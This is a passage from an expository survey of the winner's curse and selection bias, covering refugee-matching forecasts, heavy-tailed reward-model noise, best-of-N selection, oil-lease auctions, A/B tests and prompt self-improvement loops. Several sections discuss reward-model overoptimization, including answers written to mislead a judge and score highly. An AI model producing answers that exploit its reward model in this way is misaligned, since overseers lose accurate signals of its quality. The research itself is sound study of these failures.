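To find out how often researchers rely on such forecasts, Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* for papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize decisions and reported the improvement. They found 875 papers, used a language model to narrow these to 111 based on titles and abstracts, then read those in full and kept 55. Of these, 53 estimated the improvement with a model's own predictions, and 35 used exactly the same model that had chosen the decisions. To support their estimates, 25 cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited its stability across samples. Only four trained an evaluation model on separate data. Nine reported confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimization.

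The review shows how common the method is but not how large the papers' errors were, so the researchers simulated refugee placement in the United States. Earlier studies had proposed matching refugees to cities by predicted employment, and had forecast employment gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation used the published distributions of refugees' characteristics and of placements across 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one for the refugee and one for the location. Because every location was full, moving one refugee to a better location meant moving another to a worse one, so no assignment could change the expected employment rate.

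The researchers trained three kinds of model on 33,000 simulated refugees, used each to assign another 1,000, and repeated the test 250 times. All three predicted gains when there were none. Gradient-boosted trees, the method in one of the original studies, predicted gains of around 60%. The other two, a regularized regression and a type of random forest, had smaller but substantial errors. Evaluating the assignments with models retrained on resampled data removed most of the error for the random forest, part of it for the boosted trees, and none for the regression. Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these results, because the order changed in other versions of the simulation.

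The alternative is to use only real outcomes. Inverse probability weighting uses the outcomes of refugees who happened to go where the new method would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. It is unbiased when the original placements were random with known probabilities. But if the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match by chance, so the estimates vary widely.

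The simulation proves that the forecasts can be entirely false, but it leaves open whether the published ones were. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) went back to the real records. Its team includes researchers from one of the original studies. The observed employment rate was 33.7%, and the original model had forecast a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting estimated the gain at 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. Two methods that combine real outcomes with model predictions gave 9.6 and 10.8 points. On newer data, the model forecast 8.4 points and the weighting method gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

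Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original gains. They suggest that their models had pulled predictions far enough towards the average to prevent it. In the newer analysis they used posterior means, which they note are reliable only if the prior is reasonable. Most of their estimates were statistically significant, so matching probably does help, but the intervals are too wide to rule out an overestimate of several points.

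Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem. There is enough data to train a model that passes the usual tests, but not enough to check its forecasts for the options the optimizer chooses. A reward model can have the same problem when it selects unusual answers, though having people judge those answers is much cheaper than resettling families to see whether they find work.

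## How the distribution of errors decides whether more selection helps

Even if every score is the true value plus random noise, including for the most extreme actions, selecting harder can make the result worse, depending on the shape of the noise distribution. Normal noise with the same distribution for every action never has this effect, but t-distributed noise did in the firms that Denrell and colleagues simulated.

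### Two explanations for a high score

Suppose half of a language model's answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. An answer that scores 10 is either a good answer with noise of 9 or a bad answer with noise of 10. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer noise of 10 is than noise of 9.

If a high score could come from either a good answer with noise of 9 or a bad answer with noise of 10, the distribution of the noise affects which is more likely. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, noise of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than noise of 9, so the answer is almost certainly good. Under a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, the tails shrink by the same factor with every unit, so noise of 10 is 2.7 times rarer than noise of 9, just as noise of 3 is 2.7 times rarer than noise of 2. Under a t-distribution with three degrees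 of freedom, noise of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than noise of 9, and noise of 100 is almost as common as noise of 99.

| Score | Chance the answer is good, normal noise | Laplace noise | t-distributed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The t-distribution is heavy-tailed, while the normal and Laplace distributions are light-tailed. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary. If the two quantities are a true value and noise, and the noise has a much heavier tail, the extreme one is nearly always the noise.

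*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for a chooser who accepts only answers that score above some threshold. If the noise is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of unselected answers. If the noise has a tail lighter than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to the heavy-tailed case, although the result there is no worse than not selecting.

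Among the top-scoring answers, bad ones can even score higher on average than good ones. Suppose the noise follows a power law whose density falls with the fourth power of its size. Noise above 10 then averages 15, and noise above 9 averages 13.5. To score above 10, a bad answer with a true value of 0 needs noise above 10, while a good answer with a true value of 1 needs noise above 9. The bad answers that pass therefore score 15 on average, and the good ones score 14.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation between score and true value a strong Goodhart's law.

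Heavy-tailed noise does no such damage if the true values have an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation among top answers then approaches 1. The damage may also appear only under very strong selection. In one of their examples, both the true values and the noise follow power laws, and the noise has the heavier tail but a tiny variance. The average true value keeps rising until the chooser is selecting about the top one in four million.

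### What a limit on KL divergence can do

Developers hope that the KL penalty will limit such errors. The ideal model trained with this penalty reweights each answer by exp(score/β), which equals exp(true value/β) × exp(noise/β). If true value and noise are independent, the first factor shifts the true values just as it would without noise. If the true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their average becomes 1/β, so weakening the penalty from β = 1 to β = 0.25 raises it from 1 to 4. Normal noise adds an overestimate that also grows, but it does not lower the average true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that for light-tailed, independent noise and unbounded true values, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

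For heavy-tailed noise, exp(noise/β) has an infinite average, so this formula does not define a model. Kwa and colleagues showed that some models can achieve an arbitrarily high average score at almost no KL divergence. If the original model's scores follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, about one answer in 900 million scores above 1,000. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original, scores about 15 higher on average. Its KL divergence is 0.15 nats, less than that of choosing the better of two answers. A model that instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times also scores about 15 higher on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

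Both models behave normally at least 99% of the time. If noise causes the extreme scores, the models' average true value hardly changes. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average score by at most 0.55.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, in which case the true value might also rise. The proof does not require independent noise, but it establishes little when true values are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the result, warns that the average true value could then go to minus infinity.

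A limit on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does, would exclude these models. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. It is about 11 nats for the model that sometimes scores above 1,000 and 18 for the one that sometimes scores above a million. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise when the noise has a tail that falls like exp(−x^θ), with θ between 0 and 1. They also showed that the average score under best-of-N grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). Neither result guarantees that the true value improves. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, capping the factor by which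 any action's probability can rise, much as a quantilizer does, still gives a positive result with heavy-tailed noise.

### Noise that depends on true value

Many of these results assume that error is independent of true value, which is doubtful for a reward model. An answer written to mislead its judge may score high because it is deceptive, so a large positive error comes with a low true value.

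Kwa and colleagues think that dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true value fall under strong optimization. The public reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed. On 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the reward model Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normal. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high scores found nothing extreme. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the noise is light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

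The problem can remain even if the noise averages zero at every true value. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Noise is normal with variance 4 for true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. An answer that scores 2 has an expected true value of 0.88, but one that scores 3 has an expected true value of only 0.45, because an ordinary answer with a lot of noise is much more common than an answer worth 3. As selection gets stronger, the average true value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues claim, because among the noisy answers those worth nearly 1 need the least noise to reach a given score. If the noise were independent of true value, with variance 4 throughout, the average true value would grow without limit.

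El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the noise has the same mean and variance at every true value but a heavier tail for worse actions. As selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected actions goes to minus infinity. Nobody could predict this from the mean and variance of the noise, even with perfect measurements of both.

Even when noise is normally distributed, picking the highest-scoring answer can do worse than picking at random if the noise is larger for bad answers. Suppose half of all answers are good, worth 1, and scored with noise of standard deviation 1. The other half are bad, worth 0, and scored with noise of standard deviation 1.5. An answer that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being good, but this falls to 37% at a score of 4 and 2% at a score of 6. The highest-scoring of four answers is good about 64% of the time, while the highest-scoring of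 1,000 is good only about 21% of the time.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved the general result, which they call "scale beats shift". If an answer is worth r and its noise has standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the probability density of a score s is

−s²/(2σ²) + s·r/σ² + terms that do not grow with s

For large s, the s² term outweighs the s term. The coefficient of s² depends only on σ, so an extreme score most likely comes from the type of answer with the largest σ, whatever its true value. If true values are bounded and one level of true value has the noisiest scores, the true value of the answer selected by best-of-N converges to that level as N grows. The mixture of precise and noisy scores in the earlier example did less damage because its noise was unrelated to true value.

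Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the decline begins for questions with right and wrong answers. They assume normal scores, with a higher mean for right answers and a larger standard deviation for wrong ones. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

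In the example with good and bad answers, this estimate is about 7, slightly above the number at which selection works best. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. With the means and variances that Yano and colleagues report for answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it is about 22 for one reward model on school mathematics problems and roughly 25,000 for another on competition problems.

### Best-of-N as an average over score ranks

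Gui and colleagues also describe best-of-N without assuming any particular distribution. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers with score rank u, meaning that they outscore a fraction u of the original model's answers. Averaging Q over the density of the winner's rank gives the winner's expected true value:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. Only the ranks of the scores enter the formula, so stretching or compressing the scale of a reward model's scores changes nothing. As N grows, the average depends more and more on the highest ranks. At N = 64, about half of the weight falls on the top 1% of answers.

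For example, suppose that an answer's true value equals the fraction of answers that score below it, except that the top-scoring 1% are worthless. A random answer is then worth 0.49 on average. The highest-scoring of ten answers is worth 0.81 on average, but the highest-scoring of 64 is worth 0.51, and the highest-scoring of 500 less than 0.01. The worthless answers lower the average value of all answers by only 0.01, so a test on random answers would hardly detect them.

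One more answer affects the outcome only if it outscores the current winner, which gives

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

The factor u^N is the chance that the first N answers all rank below u, and 1 − u is the chance that the next answer ranks above u. If Q never falls as u rises, every term is positive or zero, so an extra answer never hurts on average. V cannot change direction more often than Q does, so if Q rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can safely stop at the first N where another answer no longer helps.

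When true values have an upper limit and the noise is independent, Gui and colleagues distinguish three regimes by how steeply the logarithm of the noise density falls in the far tail.

| Noise | Slope far out in the tail | Result of best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps getting steeper | Approaches the highest possible true value |
| Laplace with scale b | Settles at 1/b | Levels off between the average and the highest value |
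| t-distribution | Flattens towards zero | Returns to the average |

In the example with equal numbers of good and bad answers, the chance of selecting a good answer approaches 100%, 73% and 50% respectively. In the Laplace case, the expected true value of the selected answer approaches the average true value of all answers, with each answer weighted by exp(true value/b).

Selecting from more answers never does harm under normal or Laplace noise, because the logarithm of the noise density never curves upwards. Gui and colleagues show that if the logarithm does curve upwards somewhere, some mix of good and bad answers will make the expected true value fall as the score rises. Even under normal noise, improvement can be very slow. When true values vary continuously up to their limit, halving the remaining shortfall from that limit eventually requires raising the number of answers, N, to the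 fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

Under t-distributed noise, the best N depends mainly on how heavy the tail is. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, the best N was 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and about 23 for five. Tripling the scale of the noise barely changed these numbers.

### Simulations

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 synthetic settings. They combined three distributions of true value, nine kinds of noise and six correlations between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each setting, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates.

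True values in the main 54 settings were uniform, with a standard deviation of 1. The result peaked early and then declined in 24 of these settings, kept rising to N = 512 in 20, and levelled off or was unclear in 10. All 24 declines occurred with noise from t-distributions with six or fewer degrees of freedom, at every correlation, and none occurred with normal noise.

A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. Under the heaviest-tailed noise, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30. Under a rule of thumb suggested by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, selection at a correlation of 0.95 should be no narrower than about the top third. In this simulation, selecting roughly the top 3% was best, so the rule seems too cautious here.

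Twelve further settings used normally distributed noise whose spread depended on true value. When better actions had noisier scores, the result kept improving to N = 512 in all six settings. When worse actions had noisier scores, it declined in four of the six, and in the worst case fell below random choice. In one of those four, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary pairs does not rule out this failure.

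### Tests on mathematics and code

For a controlled test, Gui and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition and 1,319 school math problems. Four reward models each scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

No reward model showed a statistically significant decline in accuracy when the question was included, but one did when it was left out. On the competition problems, Tulu-3 8B was most accurate at N = 4, and its accuracy was six percentage points lower by N = 256. The missing question doesn't fully explain the decline, which nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder. Presenting the answer alone also changed the chat format, which may have confused the reward model.

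A broader test used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four 2024 language models. Thirteen reward models scored answers on five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. In six of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, all of them on programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer.

One of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, helped slightly at N = 2 and then lost six percentage points by N = 32. For three others, any selection was harmful, and the highest-scoring of 32 answers was 8 to 17 points less accurate than a random one. The effect was less certain for the other two. High-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax and built-in documentation, so they may have looked more polished.

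These six failures are weak evidence for a problem confined to the extreme tail, because the reward models were bad at scoring code in general. Four of the six ranked right programs above wrong ones less than half the time, and the other two barely did better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted where limiting N would help almost as well as the tail measure did. When Gui and colleagues chose a limit on N using half of the data and tested it on the other half, the limit gained nine percentage points on the six failing pairs but less than one point across all 65.

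Yano and colleagues tested much larger samples, up to N = 8,192 answers per problem, with six reward models. Scores usually varied more among wrong answers than among right ones, which should eventually make accuracy fall as N grows. Yet for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, overall accuracy rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192, even though it fell from 16% to 5% on the subset of problems where selection caused harm.

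### What a finite sample cannot show

Suppose one answer in a million is bad but receives an enormous score by mistake. Only about 0.1% of samples of 1,000 contain such an answer, so the error rarely affects which answer is selected. A sample of ten million almost always contains one, so the selected answer is almost always bad.

If two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, their expected results for best-of-N differ by at most N·δ times the range of true values. Gui and colleagues conclude that no measured curve can rule out a later decline, because a defect could always be too rare to show up at the largest N tested. In their own simulations with t-distributed noise (30 degrees of freedom), for example, the result kept rising up to N = 512, although it provably must return to the average eventually.

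Gui and colleagues suggest looking for this danger by plotting the logarithm of the fraction of bad answers that score above each level. The curve gets steeper under normal noise, becomes straight under Laplace noise, and flattens under heavy-tailed noise. But a plot based on 10,000 answers will usually miss an error that affects one in a million. They therefore advise developers never to assume that a curve rising with N will keep rising beyond the largest N they have tested.

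## Measurements of the overestimate when the chosen option is tested again

An option's true value can't be observed directly, but testing the winner again shows how much its first score overestimated it. Each score is the true value plus noise, so subtracting the second score from the first leaves only the difference between the two noises. Only the noise in the first score helped the option win. If the second noise averages zero regardless of the first, the average drop from the first score to the second equals the average overestimate.

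An error that affects both scores equally cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so this method cannot detect it. The method therefore works best when both scores are random samples of what the chooser cares about.

### Oil leases and jars of coins

In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had been a poor investment. Companies bid for each tract in sealed auctions, and the oil under a tract is worth about the same to all of them. If companies with higher estimates bid more, the winner will often be the company that overestimated the tract's value most. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) quotes their finding that, excluding the cheap land bought before 1950, the Gulf had paid less than a local credit union. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported their explanation with a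 formal model and showed that it applies much more generally.

The problem is harder in competitive bidding than when choosing among one's own estimates, because a bidder sees only its own estimate and has to work out what winning would imply about everyone else's. With more rivals, a company must bid higher to win, but winning against 50 rivals is also a stronger sign of a mistake than winning against two. Thaler distinguishes a winner who loses money from one who earns less than expected. The shortfall from what the winner expected is the overestimate, and it can occur even if the company bid cautiously enough to make a profit.

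The bids show how noisy the estimates were. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%.

Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen later calculated the returns on 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969. The average lease lost $192,128 in present value, 62% of the leases were dry, and only 22% were profitable. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau analysed the same sales under different assumptions, including a lower discount rate, and found that the companies would have made profits even at constant oil prices. But 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more if they had scaled down all their bids. Texaco would have done best by bidding 15% of what it did, although a company singled out for such an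 extreme result was probably also unlucky.

Returns alone don't show how large the overestimate was, because nobody recorded what the companies expected to earn. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* reports that economists have often hotly debated whether the curse exists in these auctions. An experimenter can avoid this problem by auctioning something of known value.

In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) auctioned four items in each of 12 classes, with 419 business students in all. The items included 800 pennies and 200 large paper clips valued at four cents each. The students didn't know that every item was worth $8. Each student wrote down an estimate of the item's value, a 90% confidence range and a bid. The researchers then calculated the average winning bid for each group size from 4 to 26 bidders, using all the groups of that size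 that could be drawn from the class.

The items were worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost $2.01 on average. If the items had been worth $5.13, so that the estimates were right on average, the average loss would have been $4.88. The average winning bid was below $8 in 22 of the 48 auctions, and a few very high bids raised the overall average.

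Students hardly adjusted their bids for uncertainty or for the number of rivals. A student whose confidence range was a dollar wider bid only three cents less, other things being equal. As a result, each additional bidder raised the average winning bid by about 18 cents, and each extra dollar of average uncertainty raised it by $3.61. These figures are rough, since the two factors together explained only 18% of the variation in winning bids.

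Experience may not prevent the problem. Thaler describes experiments by Kagel and Levin in which groups of three to five bidders usually made profits, while groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction, when ideal bidding would have earned $4.68. In a similar experiment, managers of construction firms did no better than students, even though they bid for contracts professionally. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own industry that didn't apply in the laboratory.

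### Online experiments

Internet companies such as Meta launch the product changes that did well in randomized experiments. They aren't bidding against rivals for these changes, so any overestimate comes from their own selection.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, measured the overestimate in 1,026 experiments by one product team. They randomly split each experiment's users into two halves and used the first half to select experiments with a statistically notable effect on user engagement, in either direction. They selected 168 experiments, but about 103 would have passed the threshold even if no change had any effect. In the second half, the selected effects were smaller on average, and they shrank more in experiments with fewer users.

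Small measured effects shrank nearly to zero, while the largest hardly shrank at all. One would expect this if most changes do almost nothing and a few have large effects. A normal prior cannot produce this pattern, because it shrinks every effect by the same proportion. A Laplace prior limits the correction to a fixed amount. If the prior and the noise both have standard deviation 1, a normal prior reduces a measured effect of 10 to 5, and a Laplace prior only to about 8.6.

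Deng and colleagues also simulated a case in which 90% of changes had no effect and the rest had heavy-tailed effects. Shrinkage with a normal prior fitted to 100 past experiments nearly doubled the typical error for the strongest results. A prior that mixed zero, normal and Laplace components reduced the error. In the real experiments, most corrections they tried predicted the second half better than the raw results did.

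Companies also add up the measured gains of everything they launched, and the total includes the overestimates. Lee and Shen (2018) developed a correction for such totals at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse*. Suppose a company tests 100 useless changes, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and launches those that measure above 1.645. About five will pass, with an average measured gain of 2.06, so the company will report a total gain of about 10 when the real gain is zero.

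For a change with true effect μ, noise of standard deviation σ and launch threshold K, the expected contribution to this error is

σ·φ((K − μ)/σ)

where φ is the bell curve. Since μ is unknown, the correction uses the measured effect in its place. In the example it would subtract about 14 on average, which is somewhat too much, because measured effects are more spread out than true ones. As Deng and colleagues point out, the correction applies to the total and not to any single change.

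*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that running more experiments of limited size does not remove this bias. A rule for deciding what to launch can therefore look good on past experiments because it fits their noise, and then do badly on new ones. An Amazon paper, *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), warns that the inflated totals can also distort how a company divides resources among its teams.

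### Which error matters for which decision

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two quantities that people call the winner's curse. The selective winner's curse is the winner's score minus the winner's true value, which is the overestimate. The global winner's curse is the winner's score minus the true value of the best option. The difference between them is the regret, meaning the value lost by not choosing the best option:

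selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret

In Smith and Winkler's example with options one unit apart, these are 0.54, 0.22 and 0.32.

According to Berman and colleagues, the selective version suits a government that compares many policies once and needs to forecast what the winner will achieve. They recommend the global version for a company that tests challengers against a well-optimized current product. But the company will get the true value of whichever product it launches, so the selective version seems just as relevant to whether switching is worth the cost. Someone who only wants to pick the best option should minimize regret, which depends on the choice, not the forecast.

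In simulations with two versions and 20 to 100 participants, the best correction depended on how much the versions differed. Cross-fitting removed the selective bias best when the versions were equal or moderately different. It chooses a winner on one half of the data and measures it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. When the versions differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected score was best, because there was little bias to remove and correcting it only added noise. Choosing by the uncorrected scores on all the data gave the lowest regret throughout.

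Holding back data for a second measurement can therefore make the choice worse. Suppose a company tests two versions that differ by 0.5 standard deviations, with 20 participants each. If it chooses using all the data, it picks the wrong version 6% of the time, and the winner's score is too high by 0.036 standard deviations on average. Choosing with half the data and measuring the winner with the other half removes this overestimate, but raises the chance of picking the wrong version to 13%. The average true value of the chosen version falls by 0.037 standard deviations, about as much as the overestimate that was removed. The company can avoid this loss by choosing with all the data and then collecting new data on the winner.

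### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, by Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft, studies selection by AI systems that try to improve themselves. A language model starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, or generation, the model is given the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and it writes four new versions of the instruction. The system scores these on a fixed set of selection questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance.

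The tasks, all with known answers, were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers also scored instructions on 600 questions that the system never used for selection. This measures the true effect of a rewrite to within about 2 percentage points, while a score on 16 questions can only change in steps of 6.25 points.

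The mathematical model divides the error in a rewrite's measured gain into two parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + separate error

All four rewrites are compared with the same current instruction on the same questions. If that instruction scored too high on those questions by chance, all four rewrites look worse by the same amount. This shared error averages zero on a fresh set of questions, so the average overestimate for the best-measured rewrite comes only from the separate errors, which affect each rewrite individually and can make one beat the other three. By the earlier formula for options that vary in quality, the overestimate is 1.03 × S / √(T + S), where S is now the variance of the separate error alone and T is the variance of true gains among the rewrites in a round. In several settings, true gains had a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the separate error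 has a standard deviation of 6 points with 16 questions, the overestimate is 1.03 × 36/√85, or 4.0 points. With 256 questions, the error's standard deviation falls to 1.5 points and the overestimate to 0.3.

The system adopts a rewrite only if it appears to improve on the current instruction, which adds a second selection. Suppose a rewrite is actually 5 points worse, and its measured gain has noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. It will pass 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain will average 2.6 points, an overestimate of 7.6 points. Such cases are common because most rewrites after the first round did harm. Only 4% to 39% improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

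### Predicted and observed overestimates

Hu and Tang first checked the formula by repeatedly splitting the 600 held-out questions into a small set used to select the winner and a larger set used to estimate the true effects. With 16 selection questions, the winner's true advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. Across nine settings and several set sizes, the normal model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution of true effects reduced the error to 0.034.

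A harder test used a prior from separate pilot runs to predict the overestimates in complete runs. The table gives averages, in percentage points, over four combinations of model and task.

| Selection questions | First-round adoptions, observed | First-round adoptions, predicted | Adoptions over an already selected instruction, observed | Same, predicted for fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
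| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The close match in the first round is partly luck, because the predictions for individual settings were further off. With 16 questions, the prediction for the smaller model was 5.9 points on TREC and 7.0 on Banking77, but the observed values were 1.9 and 12.9. Each of these figures is an average over only four to six adoptions.

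Later adoptions overstated their gains by less than the formula predicts for fresh questions, probably because the system reuses its selection questions. If the current instruction scores 75% on them but has a true accuracy of 62%, a rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% will usually lose unless it benefits from the same luck. Past luck therefore makes it harder for new rewrites to win, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. They did not isolate this mechanism experimentally.

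The errors still accumulated. After subtracting the starting instruction's error, the current instruction's score in later rounds was too high by 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

### Whole runs and acceptance rules

For their main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting the runs and used new held-out questions. They ran greedy acceptance eight times in each setting. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

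| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Same, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the system with 16 questions recorded an average improvement of 12.5 points while its held-out accuracy fell slightly. Using 256 questions took sixteen times as much evaluation and clearly improved held-out accuracy on TREC, but not on the other two tasks.

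In theory, a stricter acceptance rule should help when most rewrites are harmful. The best rule for a single decision adopts the rewrite with the highest posterior mean, provided that it is above zero. For a single rewrite, this means that the measured gain must exceed

−(average true gain) × (noise variance) / (variance of true gains)

If rewrites lose 9 points on average, their true gains have a standard deviation of 7 points, and the gain measured on 16 questions has a noise variance of 72, the threshold is 13 points. To reach it, a rewrite would have to produce at least three more correct answers than the current instruction. With 256 questions, the noise variance falls to 4.5 and the threshold to 0.8 points.

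Over whole runs, however, none of the tested rules did better than greedy acceptance. With 16 questions, a rule based on posterior means ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. It did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run. Choosing a rewrite on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance. On TREC, a standard significance test did worse by 7 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger, because it rejected nearly every rewrite. In eight runs of the smaller model, it adopted two rewrites, while greedy acceptance adopted 22, of which only four were harmful.

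The rules improved single decisions on fresh questions. But rejecting a good rewrite also prevents later rewrites from building on it, and lock-in may already make greedy acceptance fairly cautious. The study would probably have detected an average improvement of 3.2 points from the posterior-mean rule, but it could have missed a smaller one.

The overestimate also appeared in GEPA, a published program that evolves prompts by having a language model reflect on its failures. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation scores rose by 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. With 256 questions, the measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set did not make the final prompts better, perhaps because the smaller set left more of the budget for trying new prompts. The GEPA paper reports results on separate test questions, so this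 error does not affect its published gains.

### Fresh measurement as a remedy

Of the reliable corrections in the study, testing the final instruction on new questions took the fewest evaluations. Hu and Tang set aside 64 questions not used for selection and scored only two instructions on them, the starting one and the one in use after 19 rounds. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used to compare rewrites in a run with 16 selection questions. The table shows how well each method estimated the real gain in those runs, in percentage points.

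| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Typical error of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own selection scores | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection scores after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average error without any new data, but it was too strong on TREC and too weak on the other tasks. It estimates how much of a rewrite's lead over the other three is luck, but it cannot detect an error that all four rewrites share. Testing on new questions corrects for both the luck and the shared error. The remaining error of 5.7 points is about as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. Reliably detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

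The fresh score should replace the old one. In the earlier example with 16 options, where true values and noise both have variance 1, the winner's first score averages 2.50 and a second measurement would average 1.25. Averaging the two gives 1.88, which still includes half of the overestimate. Once someone uses the fresh questions to choose, scores on those questions also tend to overestimate the chosen option. A team that runs the whole process ten times and keeps the run with the best result on the 64 questions needs new questions to measure how good that run is.

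In the studies of product changes and instructions, the first score came from a small random sample and the second from a new sample of the same measure, so their errors were independent. A reward model's error may be systematic and recur when the same model, or a second one trained on similar data, scores the winning answer again, so the second measurement has to come from another source.

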